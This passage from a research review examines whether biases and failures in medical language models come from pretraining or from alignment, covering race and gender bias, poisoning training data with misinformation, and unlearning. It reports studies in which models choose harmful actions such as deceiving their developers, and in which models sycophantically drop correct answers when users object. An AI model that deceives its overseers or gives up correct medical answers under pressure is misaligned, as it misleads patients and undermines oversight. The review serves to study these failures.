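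| Task | Model | Gap in logits, Black minus White | Odds of "Yes" for Black patients relative to White | Change in the yes–no difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 1.67 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.3% |

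All five gaps are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of steering. The smaller model favoured Black patients for pain relief. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so a higher risk estimate is not wrong in itself. The researchers count it as bias because the task was to look for evidence in one patient's notes.

This time they switched off every race-related feature they had identified, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and did not change in the other three tasks. Switching off the features in five layers at once worked no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "Yes" for White patients.

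The models' answers depended on race, yet removing all the race features the researchers could find hardly affected that dependence. A developer who finds no suspicious features in a model therefore cannot conclude that the model is unbiased.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex notes, race is scattered through the model and mixed with clinical ideas. An earlier paper, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It used activation patching on OLMo 7B Instruct. Before patching, 98% of the sarcoidosis patients the model invented were women. Copying in the activations for "Male" at a single middle layer, at double strength or more, made every patient a man. Activations from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and even changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers.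 Patching one layer had a weaker effect on race than on gender, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked best.

### Direct questions and indirect tests

Inspecting a model's insides requires its weights, but researchers can use indirect tests to look for hidden associations in commercial models too. The best-known evidence comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. On a standard test with questions such as which of two people did something wrong, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. But when the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

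Across eight aligned models, the word test showed stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 subjects. In a second test, the models invented two people and divided two roles between them, for example giving a wedding workshop to Julia and a management workshop to Ben. These choices were also biased on average, though less strongly. The models refused 20% of the role questions and none of the word lists, which suggests that word lists don't resemble the requests that aligned models are trained to refuse.

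Bai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show what alignment changed. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had made an early comparison of models with and without training on human feedback. They showed models the same message in African American English and in standard American English and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writer. They also asked the models about African Americans directly. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for the direct question improved from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. The adjectives for the dialect changed only slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

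Masking would produce this pattern. However, the two models may differ in more than human feedback, and both are now old. Later work suggests how pretraining and alignment could both contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some large text collections, and that the reward models used in alignment often give higher scores to mainstream English.

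Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share their pretraining. When the models were asked directly whether they agreed with associations between "black" and bad traits, guilt or weapons, the base model gave a biased answer 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. In word-association tests, the base model gave a biased answer 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment increases indirect bias.

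Part of that increase may come from the aligned model following instructions better. A model that answered at random would score about 50% on both tests, and the base model scored close to that. Alignment may have made an existing association easier to measure.

A bigger problem is that "black" and "white" are also colours. When the prompt specified colours, the aligned model's score was almost the same, at 93.6%. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected of an unbiased model. They found that the aligned model tends to represent the ambiguous words as colours, and argue that this stops its safety training from taking effect. In a smaller Llama model, inserting activations from a phrase about race lowered the score from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model is processing "black" as a colour, the test may partly measure the word's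 ordinary use in phrases for bad moods and bad luck, rather than associations with Black people.

A medical version of the test largely avoids this ambiguity. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 24 subjects in health care, using labels such as "African American patients" and "Caucasian patients". Scores run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 for linking African American patients with words such as "non-compliant", which Keeling worried about in hospital notes. The model had to assign each word to one group or the other, so the score measures its bias when it cannot decline to choose, not how often it would call a patient non-compliant unprompted.

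Reasoning lowers these scores in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test on 15 stereotypes. Turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181 but hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude model was the same in both conditions, so reasoning hid the association without removing it. Apsel and Jones add that a lower score may not mean less bias on other tasks.

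### Associations that do not reach a decision

An association inside a model does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's answers. Hu and colleagues make this point about race, which a model has to represent to understand a sentence about it. In their tests, the most active group of units did not always influence the answer most.

In the word test by Jia, Wen and colleagues, bias about patients' health insurance reached the maximum score of 1. When ChatGPT-4o had to choose between an insured and an uninsured patient in a medical scenario, its score was −0.16, slightly in favour of the uninsured. The pattern for religion was the opposite, with weak associations but the most biased decisions of any category.

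Overall, 66.4% of the decisions in that study followed the stereotype. According to its abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the detailed results are all below 1 (0.166 for race and 0.055 for gender), which means that stronger associations went with fewer stereotyped decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training. A reversed label in the analysis could also produce these numbers. Either way, the study is poor evidence that a word test can predict how a model will treat patients.

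Clinical details can also weaken the effect of an association. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them give a single appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. When asked directly, every model answered that the two deserved equal treatment. But most models chose cisgender patients more often for gynaecology, and the OpenAI and Gemini models chose transgender patients more often for HIV tests and mental health care. These preferences weakened but did not disappear when the researchers added symptoms of equal urgency to both profiles.

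## Training experiments that separate pretraining from fine-tuning

To find which stage of training caused a pattern, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. Audits, word tests and examinations of a finished model's internals cannot show which stage was responsible.

For the invented disease, the ideal experiment would start with two collections of text that differ only in their descriptions of patients. In one, 80% of the patients belong to group X, and in the other 40% do. Researchers would pretrain the same model on each collection, several times to allow for chance, and then put every copy through the same alignment. Suppose the base models write 80% and 40% of their cases about group X. If the aligned models write 78% and 41%, alignment has barely changed the effect of the pretraining text. If they write 50% and 49%, alignment has erased that effect,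 at least on that test. If both write 90%, alignment is raising group X's share of cases to the same level whichever text the model was pretrained on.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used cross-tuning, which swaps the fine-tuning data of existing pretrained models. They considered pretraining one model on different texts instead, but called it "costly and unrealistic".

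### Cross-tuning

The study tests language models for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The researchers tested for 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version with a biasing element. For anchoring, the neutral question asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the share should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model errs as people do, a negative score means it errs the other way, and zero means the biasing element makes no consistent difference.

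The two base models were OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu 2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seed determines the order of the training examples, among other things, so differences between the three runs show how much the results vary by chance.

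They then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which models lie close together. If fine-tuning data determines the biases, the two Tulu models should be neighbours. If the pretrained model does, the two OLMo models should be. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, it compares the average distance a to models in its own group with the average distance b to models in the other group:

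s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s over all the models is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. The researchers also calculated this average using a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios they used to test most biases. As a check, they repeated the per-scenario calculation on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

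| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| An algorithm that looks for two natural groups | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits better than grouping by fine-tuning dataset every time, and at least as well as the groups the algorithm found without labels. The pattern is especially clear for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. On valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on.

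Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The ordering in the table supports this conclusion, but the groups are not clearly separated. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% farther apart in their biases than models with the same pretraining (1.327 against 1.183). For fine-tuning data, the difference was 4%. The Llama 2 and Mistral result also supports the conclusion, but it is weak evidence on its own. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the pretrained models would occur by chance one time in ten.

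### What fine-tuning still changed

Pretraining did not determine the size of the biases, and it did not always determine their direction. OLMo's average score for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, was −0.20 after fine-tuning on Tulu 2 and 0.28 after fine-tuning on Flan. Scores also varied by chance. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu 2 that differed only in the random seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A study that fine-tuned the model only once could have reported a bias in either direction.

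The two base models showed little bias on the three measures for which the paper gives their scores. Five of the six scores were not significantly different from zero. After the original developers' fine-tuning, all six differed significantly from zero, and the largest was 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent" bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. But a model that cannot yet answer questions will also look unbiased, which could explain the near-zero scores. On MMLU, a general exam with four options per question, the base models scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about what guessing would give.

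The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as data, so "pretraining" here means everything about the base model. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike but also differ in more than their text. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo and T5 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may keep a model closer to its starting point. The developers of the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had adjusted all the weights, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

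The study's biggest limit for medicine is its choice of biases. Thirty of the 32 come from a test of managers' decisions, such as how to allocate equipment in a semiconductor company. Stereotyping, the bias closest to this report's subject, hardly appeared, with an average score between −0.06 and 0.02 for every combination of model and dataset. The study makes it plausible that associations between diseases and groups would survive fine-tuning, but it did not test any such associations.

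Current alignment training may also change models more than these datasets did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behaviour with people's in psychology experiments. Post-training made models less similar to people in every area tested, and the effect was larger in newer generations of models. The paper suggests that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. If so, results from supervised fine-tuning of older models are a poor guide to what a modern reasoning model keeps from pretraining.

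### Following gender bias through OLMo's training

Another approach is to follow one association from the training text through each stage of the same model. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for gender and occupation. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining text, and counted how often words for men and women appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Words for women were in the majority for only 28 occupations.

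The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million texts about the same occupations. The versions were the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on Tulu 2, and the Instruct version, which also had DPO. The stereotype score in the table is the distance from an even split, so zero means half the references are to women and 0.5 means all are to one sex. The score does not show which sex dominates, so the table also gives the change in women's share compared with Dolma, in percentage points.

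| | Dolma | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score, all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stereotype score, healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Stereotype score, healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Women's share, all occupations | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Women's share, healthcare practitioners | – | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
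| Women's share, healthcare support | – | −2.2 | +9.8 | +33.9 |

The base model followed Dolma closely and exaggerated its shortage of women. Fine-tuning lowered the average score, but in healthcare it raised it, because the tuned models overshot in the other direction. Anyone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that alignment had reduced the bias. Someone who used the model to write about doctors and nurses would find a new one. (The support category is less informative, since it contains only two jobs.)

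Alignment raised women's share in nearly every occupation, but traditionally male jobs still lagged behind the rest. In the Instruct model, women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

About 61% of the gendered words near occupations in Tulu 2, the fine-tuning data, were male, yet the model trained on it mentioned women more often than Dolma does. Copying the fine-tuning data would not produce this result. For the Instruct version, Thaler and colleagues point to the preference data. Both the preferred and the rejected answers mentioned men more than women, but the gap was smaller in the preferred answers. DPO learns from the difference between the two sets, so it could push a model towards mentioning women more.

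The comparison has one serious flaw, which is that the base and tuned models were prompted differently. The base model was given sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the tuned models were asked to describe a specific person. A request for a profile may produce more descriptions of women than an unfinished sentence does, even from the same model. Giving all three versions the same sentence openings would have shown how much of the shift came from the prompts. Cross-Care avoided this problem by scoring identical sentences in Llama 2 and its tuned versions, though its scores have other weaknesses.

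### Further training on hospital notes

An early medical study, *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), tested a model on the same sentences before and after a stage of training. The researchers started with SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on about two million hospital notes from MIMIC-III. BERT models fill in blanks instead of writing answers, so the researchers gave both versions sentences such as "[blank] has a pmh of hiv" ("pmh" is past medical history) and compared the probabilities of male and female words. They adjusted each probability for how likely the word was when the condition was also blank, which removes part of any general preference for one sex.

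In the table, a positive number means that naming the condition favours male words, and a negative number means that it favours female words. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Subject | Men among patients in the notes | Male minus female score, before | Male minus female score, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86* |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13* | 0.62* |
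| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54* |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07* |
| High blood pressure | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84* |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72* |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25* | 0.35* |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the notes shifted the model towards whichever sex was in the majority. Their main example of an unwanted association is high blood pressure, which is about equally common in men and women but appears more often in the notes of male patients. A model trained on these notes learns the mix of patients in one hospital's intensive care unit rather than how common the disease is in each sex.

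Mental illness does not fit that conclusion, because the model moved towards men although women were a slight majority of those patients. The model moved towards men on all eight subjects, including painkillers, and the shift was larger for "do not resuscitate" orders than for addiction, although the patients with those orders were almost evenly split between men and women. Part of the change may therefore be a general lean towards male words in hospital language that the adjustment did not remove. The patients' sex probably explains some of the change too, since HIV had both the largest shift and the largest male majority. Training another copy of the model on the same notes with the sexes swapped would separate the two explanations.

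Some problems predate medical adaptation. Before it was trained on any hospital notes, SciBERT completed a sentence about a violent patient with "hospital" if the patient was White and "prison" if the patient was Black.

The researchers also tried to prevent the model from learning patients' sex during the extra training. They added a second network, trained to detect sex from the model's activations, and penalised the model when that network succeeded. They then used the activations for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital. The number of tasks in which the model identified significantly more true cases in one sex than in the other fell only from 13 to 9. The number of gaps on two other measures of unequal treatment did not change. The second network could no longer detect sex, but a new classifier could, so the activations still contained the information.

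### A very small share of false medical text

These studies used existing text. Researchers can also alter the pretraining text on purpose, which gives stronger evidence of cause. Alber and colleagues did this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when they made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

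On a topic that few people write about, false documents could outnumber accurate ones even if they make up only one part in 100,000 of the training data.

The unchanged benchmark scores are the more worrying result for a hospital choosing a model. A medical exam tests a few hundred facts, and a model can get them all right even if it has learned something false about a subject the exam leaves out. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers should not rely on benchmarks as their main sign of safety and should also check answers against medical databases. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

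### Removing medicine from the pretraining text

The closest medical match to the ideal experiment removes medical content from the pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with or without the medical content, then gave the largest ones the same instruction tuning. One filtering method dropped whole documents, and another hid only the medical words and phrases.

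Instruction tuning taught the filtered models to answer questions but did not supply the medical knowledge that had been filtered out of their pretraining data. After tuning, they scored close to chance on MedQA and MedMCQA but did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. With the finer filter, answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct (up to 20 times, according to a chart in the same paper). One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

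Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with "unlearning", a form of fine-tuning meant to erase a subject. They applied a standard unlearning method to a model trained on the medical text, and it initially became even worse at predicting medical papers than the filtered models. But when they trained the models on medical papers again, the unlearned model recovered with about a thirteenth of the text that the most strictly filtered model needed. Most of its medical knowledge had evidently still been there. This is the best evidence in medicine that fine-tuning can hide knowledge that changing the pretraining data removes.

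The filtered models lost knowledge, though, and a skewed association might behave differently. Deleting a whole subject is also a much larger change than making the patients in case descriptions more representative. The models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show whether a larger one could learn more medicine from text the filter missed, although filtering became more effective as model size increased.

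### Altered pretraining data after alignment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the ideal design, but studied behaviour outside medicine. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. All four then had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, which explains why such experiments are rare.

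The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving the developers. Before alignment, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model with less text about AI, 51% for the one with bad examples and 9% for the one with good examples. After the same alignment, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose it 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap between these two narrowed from 36 points to 25.

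The model pretrained on more examples of bad behaviour was worse than the ordinary model before alignment but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples made the behaviour easier for alignment to target. Researchers therefore cannot predict the skew after alignment from the base model's skew alone, even when they know exactly which text caused the original skew.

Adding good examples late in base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. When the researchers added them only in the final 1%, the aligned model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many examples were spread throughout training. Continued pretraining on a modest amount of medical text might have a similarly lasting effect if alignment comes afterwards. Each model was trained only once, and the cross-tuning study showed how much scores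 can vary between runs. The differences here are large, however, and the model with good examples did almost as well on questions that none of the added documents covered (6%, against 40% for the ordinary model).

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned afterwards. One possible reason, for which it also cites evidence, is that reinforcement learning tends to settle on the solution closest to the starting model. Pretraining can also affect how far fine-tuning's effects spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on bad answers in one artificial domain and looked for bad answers in others. On the hardest task, the rate of bad answers rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of similar answers in the pretraining data grew. On the easiest,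 it stayed between 15% and 18%.

The results conflict on whether developers should delete bad text from pretraining data. Before alignment, models trained on less text about AI behaved better than the ordinary model but worse than the one trained on good examples. Rathi and Radford found that a model with no medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions, and with the strictest filter it refused twice as often as the unfiltered model. They point out that this distinction is easy, because the model only has to separate words that were in its training data from words that were not. In earlier studies of toxic language, by contrast, models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it. False claims about vaccines are probably more like toxic language, since every word in them also appears in sound medical advice. Deleting all such claims might make a model repeat them less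 often but also make it worse at recognising one when a patient brings it up.

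## Failures that alignment adds and repairs that further training achieves

A model that recognises a false claim may still repeat it when a user asks. Missing or skewed pretraining text does not easily explain this, because the model has learned the right fact but fails to act on it. Some failures of this kind begin or grow during alignment, which is evidence against the view that pretraining causes every failure and alignment only hides them. Further training can also repair failures, although few researchers have tested a repair widely enough to say that it removed the failure.

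### False advice from models that know better

Tylenol is a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen, so a note that warns people about new side effects of Tylenol and tells them to take acetaminophen instead makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes like this for 50 drugs. The drugs came from RABBITS, the earlier test in which the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

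The researchers also tried two additions to the request, permission to refuse if the model found a logical flaw and a reminder to recall the drug's brand and generic names first.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | at least 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | at least 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | at least 66% |

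Permission to refuse alone raised refusals to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o, but it hardly changed the refusal rates of the two Llama models. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained that the two names mean the same drug in 94% of cases. Llama 3 8B refused without giving that reason in 66% of cases, so its refusals may have been a response to the permission rather than to the flaw in the request.

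GPT-4's response to being given permission to refuse is the best reason to connect this failure with training for helpfulness. The added sentence contains no medical information, yet with it GPT-4 went from never refusing to refusing most of the time. The model already had the knowledge it needed, but it carried out the request by default. Supervised fine-tuning can teach that default, because most of its examples pair a request with an answer that fulfils it, and raters who prefer compliant answers can reinforce it. Chen and colleagues also attribute the failure to instruction tuning and RLHF, but they tested no base models. A base model might write the note too, because a note is a likely continuation of a request for one.

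### What each stage of training adds

Comparisons of base and tuned models show that sycophancy has more than one origin. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families, each with a base version and at least one tuned version. In one test, they put a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question and measured how much it changed the model's probabilities.

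Counting changed answers would not be enough, because a confident model can be just as suggestible and still change its answer less often. The researchers therefore calculated the lead of the model's own answer a over the suggested answer x:

gap = ln p(a) − ln p(x)

A suggestion's "push" is the amount by which it reduces this gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and B a probability of 10%, for a gap of 1.79. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 40% and 35%, and the gap is 0.13. The push is 1.66, although the model's answer has not changed. A model that began with 90% and 1% would have a gap of 4.50, so the same push would still leave a wide gap of 2.84.

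Every base model already deferred to suggestions, and a professor's suggestion influenced it more than an unreliable person's did. Pretraining can explain this, since a model that predicts text well has to learn whose statements tend to be right. In conversation, by contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when the researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every tuned model abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence. If the objection named another option, most tuned models abandoned confident answers nearly as readily as uncertain ones, which looks more like compliance than a weighing of evidence.

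Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through each stage of training and got results that partly conflict with the other study's. On a test that used mathematical and medical questions, the base models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59–78% of cases, and supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 51–61%. The objections in this test escalated to detailed arguments and citations, which base models defer to anyway, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Base models also tend to ramble in conversation, which makes their replies hard to grade.

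On a test of personal advice, fine-tuning raised the rate at which models flattered users, avoided direct guidance or accepted doubtful premises from 41–53% to 75–84%. Preference training, which researchers usually blame for sycophancy, raised this rate in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. If training for helpfulness is at fault, the example answers that developers choose for fine-tuning may matter more than raters' preferences.

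Tuning may strengthen an existing behavior instead of creating one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the heads that make the model follow a user's opinion were the same before and after instruction tuning. The ten strongest heads in the tuned model's early layers had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). Choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, but a line fitted to the early heads still shows effects about a third larger after tuning.

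### Patients who keep objecting

Patients often question what a doctor tells them, so a medical model has to withstand more than one objection. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had ten models diagnose 897 published cases and answer 1,000 questions about research abstracts with "yes", "no" or "maybe". OpenAI's o4-mini then played a user who raised four objections, starting with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of AI. The table shows how often six of the models kept their original answer through all four objections.

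| Model | Diagnoses, after one objection | Diagnoses, after four | Research questions, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

These companies probably train on much of the same web text, so these large differences more likely come from later training than from pretraining. The settings may also have contributed, since Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and limited their replies to 300 tokens. They also counted every change of answer as sycophancy, including changes from wrong to right, and did not measure how often a model changes its answer when the user simply asks again.

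Models were usually more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. On the research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that models are "paradoxically more confident in defending wrong answers", but they also noticed that models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. If many of those answers were wrong, wrong answers could have been more stable because "maybe" is easy to defend, not because the models were more confident in them.

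### False claims in hospital notes

A model can also encounter a false claim in a document, without a user insisting on it. Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, using 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they took real discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each, collected health myths from Reddit, and had physicians write 300 short scenarios. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

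Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Models were more likely to accept the claim when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 points on average when they were told that many people believed it. Yao and colleagues had found a similar ranking of sources in base models, so pretraining probably contributes to this failure.

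The notes and Reddit posts differed in their claims as well as their style, so the gap between them does not show that clinical style alone misled the models. Many web pages rebut popular myths, but few mention cold milk as a treatment for a bleeding oesophagus. Models also accepted few of the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, which used clinical language too.

### Answers kinder than people's

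Alignment can also change how a model represents people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had models answer 406 survey questions as real respondents with given characteristics, then compared the answers with those people had given. They ordered the N options from least to most benevolent and calculated

bias = Σ (i/N)(Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

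where Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers that chose option i and Gᵢ is the share of people's. Every model leaned towards socially desirable answers, and all but one leaned towards avoiding harm. The average bias was about 0.06 for each. On a question with four options, that is equivalent to about one respondent in four choosing the next kinder option.

To find the source, Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes. Tuning increased the average bias at four sizes, most in the largest model, and slightly reduced it in the 3-billion-parameter model. Because each pair shares its pretraining, this comparison is better evidence that alignment adds a bias than any audit of finished models. It may still overstate the change, because a base model that struggles to answer as a respondent could give scattered answers that show less bias by chance.

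The questions covered politics, values and risk, not medicine. A similar lean could matter in medicine if researchers use models to stand in for patients in health surveys, because the simulated patients might report more socially acceptable behaviour than real patients do.

### How far each repair reaches

Repairs act at different points, from the pretraining text to the prompt. To establish that a repair has removed a failure, researchers have to show that it also works on wordings and tasks that its designers did not train or tune it for.

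| Repair | What it changes | New wordings or tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or adding pretraining text | What the model can learn in the first place | Exams, open questions and retraining for filtering; uncovered topics for adding |
| Medical adaptation | The weights, through more medical text | Several exams and open requests, but few altered questions |
| Targeted fine-tuning | The weights, through examples of the desired answer | New subjects, with the same kind of request |
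| Reasoning training | The steps before an answer | Several tasks, with uneven gains |
| Prompting and output correction | One request or its answer | Several, with partial success |
| Retrieval of sources | The text the model sees when it answers | New diseases, but little else |

Filtering pretraining text prevents a model from learning something, which leaves less for later training to hide. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical words and phrases, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered models to reach the same level on medical text. The filtered models also failed medical exams. These results come closest to showing removal, although the filtering removed a whole subject instead of correcting a skew. Adding good examples to the pretraining text may be more practical, but the best evidence for it, from Tice and colleagues, is not medical.

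Training on more medical text can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, as training on hospital notes did for Me-LLaMA's grasp of shorthand. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 7.3 million medical documents from a German web collection, then merged each model's weights with the original's to restore its ability to follow instructions. Average accuracy on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 65.3% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 71.9% to 74.9% for a Mistral model with 24 billion. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

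Better exam scores do not make a model more sceptical. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, medical models did consistently worse than general ones, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Size may explain part of this, because smaller models generally accepted more false claims, but the result is consistent with the finding that Meditron3 readily accepted invented drugs. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused almost every prompt.

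Chen and colleagues repaired two of their models by fine-tuning them on only 300 examples, at an estimated cost of under $10 for Llama 3 8B. Each example paired the plain request for a misleading note with an answer an OpenAI model had given when the request included both additions. The training was meant to make the additions unnecessary.

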